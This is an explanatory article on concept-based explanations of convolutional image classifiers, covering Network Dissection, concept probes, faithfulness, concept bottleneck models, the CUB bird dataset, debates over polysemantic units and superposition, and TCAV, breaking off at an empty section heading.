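# Concept-based explanations of convolutional network decisions and how to validate them

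## Units, concepts, probes and faithfulness

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms that people use, such as "striped wing" or "red beak". Most work on such explanations concerns convolutional neural networks, for many years the standard tool for image recognition. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels on a set of example photographs. No one writes rules into the network or labels the weights with what they represent, so a bird classifier may identify cardinals correctly thousands of times without anyone knowing whether it relied on the red plumage, the crest or the snowy garden behind the bird. A concept-based explanation offers an answer, but it is hard to find out whether the network really uses the concepts named in the explanation.

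### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds the products, and typically replaces a negative sum with zero. The values from all positions form the filter's output, called an activation map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. A unit, also called a channel, is one such filter.

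A toy example with invented numbers shows the whole process. A greyscale image has the rows 0 1 0, 0 1 0 and 0 0 0, where 1 is bright, so it shows a short vertical bar. Unit A has a two-by-two filter with the rows −1 1 and −1 1, so it responds where bright pixels lie to the right of dark ones. In the top left corner, the filter covers the rows 0 1 and 0 1, and the sum is 2. One step to the right, it covers 1 0 and 1 0, and the sum is −2, which becomes 0 because negative sums are set to 0. Unit B's filter has the rows 1 1 and −1 −1, so it responds where bright pixels lie above dark ones, as at the lower end of the bar.

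The network then averages each map into a single number, a step called global average pooling. The averages, 0.75 and 0.5, make up the pooled feature vector. The last layer has one weight per unit for each class, and the weighted sum of the averages is the class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. If the class "streaked" has weights 2 and −1, and the class "plain" has weights −2 and 1, their logits are 1 and −1. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 88% and 12%.

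| Position | Unit A | Unit B | 2A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

Real networks do the same thing on a larger scale. The networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) had 1,024 units in the last convolutional layer and 1,000 classes. Later layers take the maps of earlier layers as input, so a late unit can respond to something far more complex than an edge. Among the units with the largest weights for the class "Lakeland terrier", Zhou and colleagues found some that responded to dogs' faces and others to fur.

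Ablation means switching off a unit, or removing a direction from a layer's activations, and measuring what changes. Setting unit A's map to zero changes the toy logits to −0.5 and 0.5, which flips the answer to "plain". Switching off unit B instead changes them to 1.5 and −1.5, which leaves the answer the same. Both results could have been predicted from the weights, but the effect of an ablation in an early layer of a deep network passes through so many further layers that the experimenter has to run the network again to see it. Ablation also works on networks that produce images. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a case in which removing the units for "tree" from an image generator gave scenes with fewer trees.

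### What a heatmap leaves out

The more familiar way of explaining an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours the regions that contributed most to a class. Zhou and colleagues obtain theirs by doing the sum above in a different order. Instead of averaging each unit's map first, they multiply the map by the unit's class weight and add up the results position by position:

*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

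where *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the activation of unit *k* at a position and *w*ₖ is its weight for the class. The last column of the table is this heatmap for "streaked". It peaks at the top left, and its average is exactly the logit. As an account of where the score came from, that is hard to fault, and it has practical value. On photographs of 200 bird species, Zhou and colleagues used heatmaps to crop each image to the likely position of the bird, and accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.8%.

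Summing over units hides how much each one contributed. The 4 at the top left could have come from a unit for redness, a unit for stripes or both. A heatmap that lights up on a bird's wing therefore doesn't show whether the wing's colour, shape or barring mattered, since all three occupy the same pixels. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats localisation and semantic interpretation as separate kinds of explanation.

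Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, showed that a highlighted patch can mislead readers, because looking at it does not reveal which visual properties the model relies on. They studied ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that scores a photograph by comparing its patches with "prototype" patches from the training set. They altered photographs one property at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape, texture) and recorded how far the similarity score fell. One prototype showed a webbed foot, and a reader would naturally assume that it detected webbed feet. But the score depended mainly on hue, and the closest matches from other species had red feet. For another prototype, centred on a red eye, hue mattered little, and the best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge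 that the edits do not isolate each property perfectly, because smoothing away texture can also slightly disturb shape.

Heatmaps also seem to give people little help in predicting what a network will detect. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people photographs with a network's results, then asked them to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in similar new photographs. Participants who also saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others and about 50% for random guessing.

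### Encoded, used, convincing

A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an image, such as a part, colour, texture or object. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) adopts the common view that a concept is anything one can describe in natural language, but it also quotes a definition on which a concept must be important for the model's decision. "Striped" is a concept whether or not a network uses stripes to make its decision. The narrower definition is awkward for testing explanations because it assumes that the concept affects the decision, which is what the test is meant to find out.

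To test whether a network encodes a concept, an investigator needs a concept dataset of images labelled for concepts, which may be separate from the classifier's training images. The investigator can run these images through the network and look for a single unit whose activations follow the labels, or train a concept probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations of a whole layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language research, describes probing formally. The original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y*, and *f*ₗ(*x*) denotes its activations at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a property *z*. The investigator freezes *f*, trains *g* on pairs of inputs and property labels, and measures *g*'s accuracy on held-out examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, much as the last layer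 of the toy network does.

A good probe score does not show that the network uses the concept. In a survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold information that later computation never accesses. Determining whether the network uses the concept requires intervening, such as with an ablation or a controlled change to the image, and then checking the network's output.

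Whether the explanation looks right to a person is the only one of the three questions that can be put to people directly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that human judges cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches a model's workings, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is whether the explanation identifies what the network actually used to reach its output. When the explanation is itself a model, fidelity measures how closely its outputs match those of the model it explains. In distillation, for example, an engineer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's outputs rather than the true labels, so a student with high fidelity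 also reproduces the teacher's errors, such as labeling a crow as a raven.

An explanation can have high fidelity and be plausible without being faithful. Suppose that nearly every red-winged blackbird in a collection of photographs perches among reeds, and that a network trained on the collection relies on the reeds. An engineer distils the network into a student model that uses a short list of weighted concepts, headed by "red shoulder patch" and "black body". The student matches the network's answer on 97 of 100 new photographs from the same collection, so its fidelity is high. It is also plausible, because a birdwatcher would recognise its concepts as field marks. But it is unfaithful: if the engineer paints out the reeds, the network changes its answer and the student does not. Another student, built on a crude reed detector, might match the network on only 85 of the 100 photographs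 and seem absurd to the birdwatcher, yet it would correctly identify the feature the network used.

Here, the wrong student scores higher for agreement on ordinary test photographs, and more photographs of the same sort would not help. As long as red shoulders and reeds appear together, we can distinguish the two explanations only with images or interventions that separate the shoulders from the reeds.

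Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" and compare the explanation with it, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies, so a strict test will always find some input on which the explanation fails. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. Terminology also varies. In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) write "fidelity" where Jacovi and Goldberg would write "faithfulness".

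### Explaining a finished network or building a readable one

Units, probes and distillation are all used to explain an existing network, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. This approach does not change the network's accuracy, but the network may never have learned the investigator's concepts, or may represent them in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead builds the concepts into the network. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those concept predictions alone. Its training images need concept labels as well as class labels. A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it and see whether the predicted class changes.

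Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the two approaches on bird photographs. Their ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5% of test images. A bottleneck model that learned concepts and species together had an error rate of 19.9%, and versions that learned the concepts without regard to the species had error rates of about 24%. The bottleneck models were better at identifying the concepts, getting 3.1% to 3.4% of the concept labels wrong, against 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network. The probes' figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the concepts are absent from most birds, so a detector that always answered "absent" would be right most of the time.

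A bottleneck model's class prediction passes through its concept scores, but this does not make the model faithful by construction. After training, a score labelled "red wing" may respond to something other than red wings. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence, and holding such models to the same tests as post-hoc explanations.

### Fine-grained classification and the CUB birds

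A classifier can tell a bird from a lorry by almost any visible difference, so an explanation could cite almost anything. Fine-grained classification separates categories that closely resemble one another, such as species of sparrow, car models or breeds of dog. These categories share the same parts in the same arrangement, so the decision has to rest on details such as a streaked breast or a pale stripe above the eye. Birds are an attractive subject for concept-based explanation because these details have names.

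The usual dataset is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. Wah and colleagues observe that some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, while birds of a single species can look very different in flight, on water or behind a branch. Their baseline system identified the correct species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs. Nine years later, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network reached 82.5% accuracy.

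Two kinds of annotation make CUB useful for checking explanations. Each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes in 28 groups, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part; belly colour alone accounts for 15. Each photograph also has the positions of 15 body parts, with any hidden parts marked as not visible. Five paid online workers marked the parts in each image, and Wah and colleagues took the median position. Researchers can use the labels to check whether a supposed red-belly detector responds to birds with red bellies, and the positions to check whether the response is located at the belly.

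Most concept models use a reduced set of 112 attributes from Koh and colleagues. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the original attribute labels are noisy. The noise arises because a single worker labelled each image, and one worker might choose "red" where another would choose "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets it. They then kept only the attributes that the vote had assigned to at least 10 species. As a result, all training photographs of a species carry identical concept labels, even when the part in question is hidden.

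Caltech, which distributes the dataset, also warns that some CUB photographs appear in ImageNet, the large image collection on which most of these networks are first trained. A network may therefore have been trained on some of the photographs used to test it.

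## Network Dissection: labelling individual units

The simplest way to connect a network to concepts is to find out what each of its units responds to. Researchers first did this by eye, gathering the image patches on which a unit was most active and writing down what the patches had in common. This is slow for a network with thousands of units, and the labels depend on who is looking. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead treated each unit as a crude tool for outlining one concept in an image, and measured how well it outlined every concept on a long list.

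### Scoring a unit

Scoring requires a dataset that marks where each concept appears in an image. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled", which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels at once. For example, if a source collection marked the left front leg of a black cat, Broden labels those pixels "cat", "leg" and "black".

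An investigator passes every Broden image through the finished network, records the activation maps of unit *k*, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Find the unit's threshold *T*ₖ, the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. Each unit needs its own threshold because some are far more active than others.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image. Late layers produce coarse maps, sometimes only 14 by 14, so the investigator fills in the values between neighbouring positions by interpolation.
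3. Mark every pixel at which the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. For image *x*, these pixels form the unit's mask, *M*ₖ(*x*).
4. Compare the mask with *L*(*x*), the pixels labelled with the concept, over the whole dataset:

IoU = Σₓ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σₓ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

A unit's score for a concept is the number of pixels in both the unit's mask and the concept's label, divided by the number in at least one of them. This score, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Both counts are totals over the images that have labels for the concept's category. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the highest-scoring one.

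Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels, and a unit's mask covers 50,000 of them (0.5%).

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Shared with the mask | In at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 30,000 | 6,000 | 74,000 | 0.081 |
| Head | 120,000 | 15,000 | 155,000 | 0.097 |
| Sky | 2,000,000 | 25,000 | 2,025,000 | 0.012 |

The unit passes for both "beak" and "head" and is labelled "head", although half of the pixels it highlights are sky. It could not have been labelled "sky", because the strict activation threshold leaves the mask too small to match a concept that covers a fifth of all pixels. Even if the whole mask lay on sky, the score would be 50,000 divided by 2,000,000, or 0.025.

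The threshold is deliberately strict. In an extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it and found that a looser threshold gives units vaguer names. One of their units responded most strongly to horses and another to paintings, but with a loose threshold the best match for both was "brown". A still stricter threshold made the method miss some objects. A unit's name therefore describes only its strongest responses, and can change if the investigator includes weaker ones.

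### What the dissected networks contained

Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting the distinct concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. Among networks trained on labelled photographs, ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, the oldest and shallowest of the four. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which ranked second. Networks trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to recognise single objects in ImageNet, plausibly because recognising a scene involves recognising the objects in it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these counts favour networks with many units. When they divided the counts by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

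*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier matched 93 concepts between them: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network's only training labels were scene names such as "hangar" and "runway", yet one of its units came to locate aeroplanes.

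The training task affected which detectors a network developed. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs, and so never saw colour in its input, had almost no colour detectors. Networks trained without labels on self-supervised tasks like this one had many texture detectors and few object detectors.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fit. For each unit of an AlexNet scene classifier, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. The comparison covers only units for which people had already agreed on a description.

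| Layer | Units people could describe | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The names are worst in the early layers, where Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that units respond to. Some disagreements between people and the method are harmless, such as when people wrote "horizontal lines" for a unit that the method named "crosswalk".

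### Rotating a layer

A layer with 256 units gives each image position 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, a list of named units would be an arbitrary selection of directions.

To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. For example, if a layer has two units, A responding to red and B to stripes, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with (A + B)/√2, which responds to both, and (B − A)/√2, which responds to stripes except where there is red. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it and compute exactly what it computed before.

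The fully rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both had detectors for clearly fewer concepts afterwards. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier from scratch on top of a rotated layer. The retrained classifier reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation.

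Units line up with named concepts far more often than random directions do, but a network can be just as accurate without this alignment. Because the rotation test compares units only with random directions, it doesn't show that units are the best directions available. Other methods search for useful directions. TCAV learns a direction from examples of a concept and tests whether a class is sensitive to it, while CRAFT finds concepts by factorising activations.

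### How much a 4% overlap means

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept and a unit's mask each cover 50,000 of the 10 million pixels in the example, the unit passes with about 3,850 shared pixels, even though 92% of its mask lies outside the concept. But a randomly placed mask would share only about 250 pixels with the concept, so passing requires about fifteen times the overlap expected by chance. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks more than claims about what one particular unit does.

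A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. The aeroplane unit in the 2020 study had an IoU of only 9%, but when Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's aeroplanes from its other objects, the balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The unit evidently detects aeroplanes much better than it outlines them. Errors in the labels may also explain part of the low IoU, because a second neural network produced the concept masks in 2020, and its own average IoU was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts.

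The larger limitation is that some units get no label. Units in VGG-16 matched 93 of the 1,825 available concepts, about 5%. Several of these concepts matched more than one unit, while other units matched none. An unlabelled unit may still be doing something intelligible. Zhou and colleagues mention units for things that have no label in Broden, such as the corner of a room, and for things more specific than its labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool. Several units may also represent a concept jointly, which a method that scores units individually cannot detect. A bird classifier would have the same problem, because Broden's eleven colours do not include "rufous" to match a unit tuned to a sparrow's rufous crown.

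### Switching units off

In 2020, Bau and colleagues used ablation to test whether a network uses its named units. They switched off units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by how much accuracy fell on training images when each was switched off, then switched off groups of them and tested the network on new images.

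For "ski resort", the four most damaging units turned out to be detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed, of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Other scenes gave similar results. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each of the 365 scene classes in turn, and accuracy on the class fell to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 units lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

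Ablation gives good evidence that the network depends on particular units for particular classes, but weaker evidence that the units are named correctly. It removes a unit's entire response, including its response to pixels outside the named concept, which may be most of the pixels it highlights. If the "snow" unit also fires on white sand and bright cloud, the drop in accuracy after switching it off would look the same whether the network was relying on snow or on large pale areas. Distinguishing the two would require changing the image, for example by recolouring the snow.

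Earlier work by Ari Morcos and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They deleted neurons singly and in groups, measured the effect on performance, and found that easily interpretable neurons were no more important to a network than confusing ones, according to DeepMind's summary (2018). *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes the finding more narrowly: removing units selective for one class did no more damage to *overall* accuracy than removing other units.

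Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters measured different things. Removing the 20 units ruined VGG-16's accuracy on "ski resort" but lowered its accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the units would have seemed unimportant in a test of overall accuracy. "Interpretable" also had different meanings. It could describe a unit that fires for one class or a unit that matches a named object, such as an aeroplane detector, which may help identify airfields, hangars and runways. In the 2020 study, units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none.

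In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that discouraged units from specialising in particular classes. Accuracy held steady or rose under moderate penalties, and fell when they encouraged specialisation instead. A trained network may depend heavily on its specialised units even if it never needed to develop them, much as the rotated AlexNet did not need its interpretable axes.

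### Longer names, and how to check them

A single word from a fixed list often describes a unit poorly, and later methods allow other kinds of description. One approach keeps the overlap score but searches for logical formulas, such as "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" or "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)". A program starts with the best single concepts and adds terms with AND, OR and NOT as long as the score improves. Another approach uses a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with text, to score every image against thousands of candidate phrases. It then labels the unit with the phrase whose scores best follow the unit's activations, so nobody has to label pixels. A third approach uses automated reasoning over an ontology, a structured catalogue of categories and their subcategories, to find the category that covers the images on which a unit is active and leaves out the rest.

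More expressive names are also easier to get wrong, because with enough terms to choose from, something will fit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scores that researchers use to judge such names. In one example, a unit that fires for pets is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the fraction of pictures activating the unit that fit the name, "pet" and "animal" both get full marks. If it is the fraction of pictures fitting the name that activate the unit, "pet", "dog" and "cat" all get full marks. IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat".

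Researchers proposed two sanity checks for the scores that measure how well a concept describes a unit. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The researchers tested 18 scores on vision and language models, including networks trained on CUB, and only five passed both checks.

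| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% of units | 99.9% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Fit to the most active images | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Network Dissection's own score therefore performs well, but the human ratings that Bau and colleagues used to confirm it do not, because raters who see only a unit's most active images cannot tell that a name is too broad. Zhou and colleagues had found an example in 2017, when a random mixture of units looked like a consistent head detector in its top images but had a low IoU over the whole dataset. Plain accuracy fails because, as with the probes on CUB, most concepts are absent from most images.

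Oikarinen and colleagues regard the checks as a minimum requirement, and neither check tests whether the classifier uses the unit.

### Units with several apparent meanings

Some units can't be given a short, accurate label because they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier from 2014. It appeared to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. They are a problem for any explanation that relies on named units, because a unit labelled "cat" may be active because the image contains a car.

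The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, two units can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The next layer estimates each feature by taking a weighted sum of the two activations, with the feature's direction as the weights, and setting negative sums to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its estimate is 1, and the other two sums are −0.5, which become 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each estimate is 0.5, half the true strength. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, such as cats and cars, but each unit helps represent several features, so its top images look like a jumble.

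Mixed units do not by themselves prove superposition, which the online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as representing more features than the activation space has dimensions. In the rotated AlexNet, every unit was a mixture by construction, yet the layer held exactly the same features as before.

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to separate the layer's features before labelling them. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that, in the early layers of InceptionV1, this method split some polysemantic units into cleaner parts and found curve detectors for orientations that had seemed to be missing.

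In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had helped establish the superposition account, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the account was wrong for InceptionV1. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The essay attributes the late layers' hard-to-interpret units to the network's architecture, which kept those layers from learning well, and to weak tools, which made the units look even harder to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret, up from almost none.

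Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. Researchers had studied units with synthetic images, which a program adjusts until the unit is as active as possible. A Chinese press account by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains the objection that the program takes shortcuts, and that whiskers and fur appear in the images because ImageNet is full of cats and dogs. Cammarata's team made synthetic images that activate the network more as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppresses a unit. On this evidence, unit 55 detects V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox and the spray from a fireboat, and round things suppress it.

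Another standard example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog units. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses the supposedly hidden combination. According to 高, tracing and ablation suggested that the "dog" units respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera, which is useful for recognising both cars and dogs.

Superposition is the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same units when they have too few units. In the most direct test of this, Cammarata's team cut one early layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition were happening, the ten units should have responded to mixes of unrelated features. Instead, they stayed interpretable and became broader, and one detected the curves that had previously taken ten separate units. Cammarata reports the same pattern in versions of the improved network across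 a 300-fold range of sizes. For example, a small version has a single unit for cars, while a large one has units for many kinds of car.

Where a unit does seem to have several jobs, Cammarata thinks it has usually grown from one job into neighbouring ones, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalisation. Some older results fit this. In 2017, Bau and colleagues noticed one unit in layer 4e of a scene-trained GoogLeNet that responded to horses and dogs and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets, and they described both as generalisations. Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes and looked at the 117 units whose labels changed. In 109 of them, the old and new concepts were similar in shape, texture, colour or type of object. For instance, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls.

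Other results are harder to reconcile with the essay. Batch normalisation, a widely used technique that speeds up training, markedly reduced the number of concepts that AlexNet's units matched, so improvements to training do not always make units more readable. The autoencoder that found the missing curve detectors found them in InceptionV1's early layers, which were not the layers with muddled units. Cammarata's team replies, according to 高, that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original units.

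According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Much of the argument has since moved to language models, which the essay also covers, but findings about them don't establish what the units of an image classifier do. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that language-model neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled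 cases or fewer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counters that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, with about a twentyfold increase from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model.

For image networks, the weak point is the phrase "easy to interpret". Cammarata concedes that the percentage of units it describes depends on how far below a unit's maximum activation one looks and on what counts as one concept. The label "V shape" covers both cats and cars, but a broad enough label can cover almost anything, and looking only at the images that activate a unit most can't show that its label is too broad. A fairer test would fix the label first, have someone else use only that label to predict the unit's activity on new images, and score the predictions with correlation or IoU. Autoencoder features and random combinations of units should be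 tested the same way.

Unit 55 would be a good place to start, because the two accounts imply different responses to pictures that are easy to make. If the unit detects V shapes, a folded paper dart should activate it and a round-faced cat seen head-on should not. If it holds separate features for cats and cars, the cat should activate it and the dart should do so only weakly.

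## TCAV: testing a class against a concept direction

A layer can represent a concept even if no single unit detects it. In 2018, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced Net2Vec, which looks for such concepts by learning a weight for each unit in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the activation maps matches the concept's outlines in labelled images. They found that most concepts needed several units, and that a single unit often helped represent several concepts.

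These weights define a direction in the layer's activation space. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, also finds a direction for each concept, but it needs only example images, not outlines. It then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises a class's score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) for people who have a finished network and want to ask about a concept that was not among its training labels.

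### From example images to a score

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra".

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Pass both sets through the network and record the activations of a chosen layer *l*. In a convolutional layer, each image gives one number per unit per position.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the direction at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV). Scale it to length 1 and call it *v*.
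4. For each zebra photograph *x*, calculate how fast the zebra logit changes as the activations move in the direction *v*. This rate is the directional derivative, *S*(*x*).
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

The directional derivative is

*S*(*x*) = lim_(ε→0) [*h*(*f*ₗ(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*ₗ(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*

where *f*ₗ(*x*) is the list of activations at layer *l*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the logit rises with each activation. If *X* is the set of zebra photographs, the score is

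TCAV = |{*x* ∈ *X* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations. Striped images give values close to (5, 4) and random images give values close to (1, 1). The direction from the random cluster to the striped one is (4, 3), and scaling it to length 1 gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). The investigator then computes the gradient for four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | *S*(*x*) |
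|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the derivative for the first photograph were 0.002 instead of 2.2, because only the sign counts. A high score therefore means that moving toward the concept raises the logit for most of the images, but it doesn't measure by how much. The derivative also measures only the effect of a tiny step from the current activations. If a zebra's stripes have already raised the logit as far as they can, the derivative will be zero even though the network relied on the stripes.

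The gradients in the table differ because the layers above are not linear. In a network that averages its last activation maps and takes a weighted sum, like the toy network in the first section, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same for every image, so a single CAV there can only score 0 or 1.

### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier trained on two arbitrary sets of photographs also yields a direction with a TCAV score. Swapping the two sets reverses the direction, so the scores of these meaningless CAVs should average 0.5, but individual scores can be far from that. At the last convolutional layer, each score would be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

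Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests, and discard the concept if the difference is not significant. Later users often compare the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images.

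The test guards against unstable directions but does not check that a direction matches its concept label, because the random images change from run to run while the concept images stay the same. If most of the striped examples were photographed on grassland, all 500 CAVs could partly encode grassland, and a highly significant score could partly reflect the class's sensitivity to grassland rather than stripes.

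### Zebras, cabs and cucumbers

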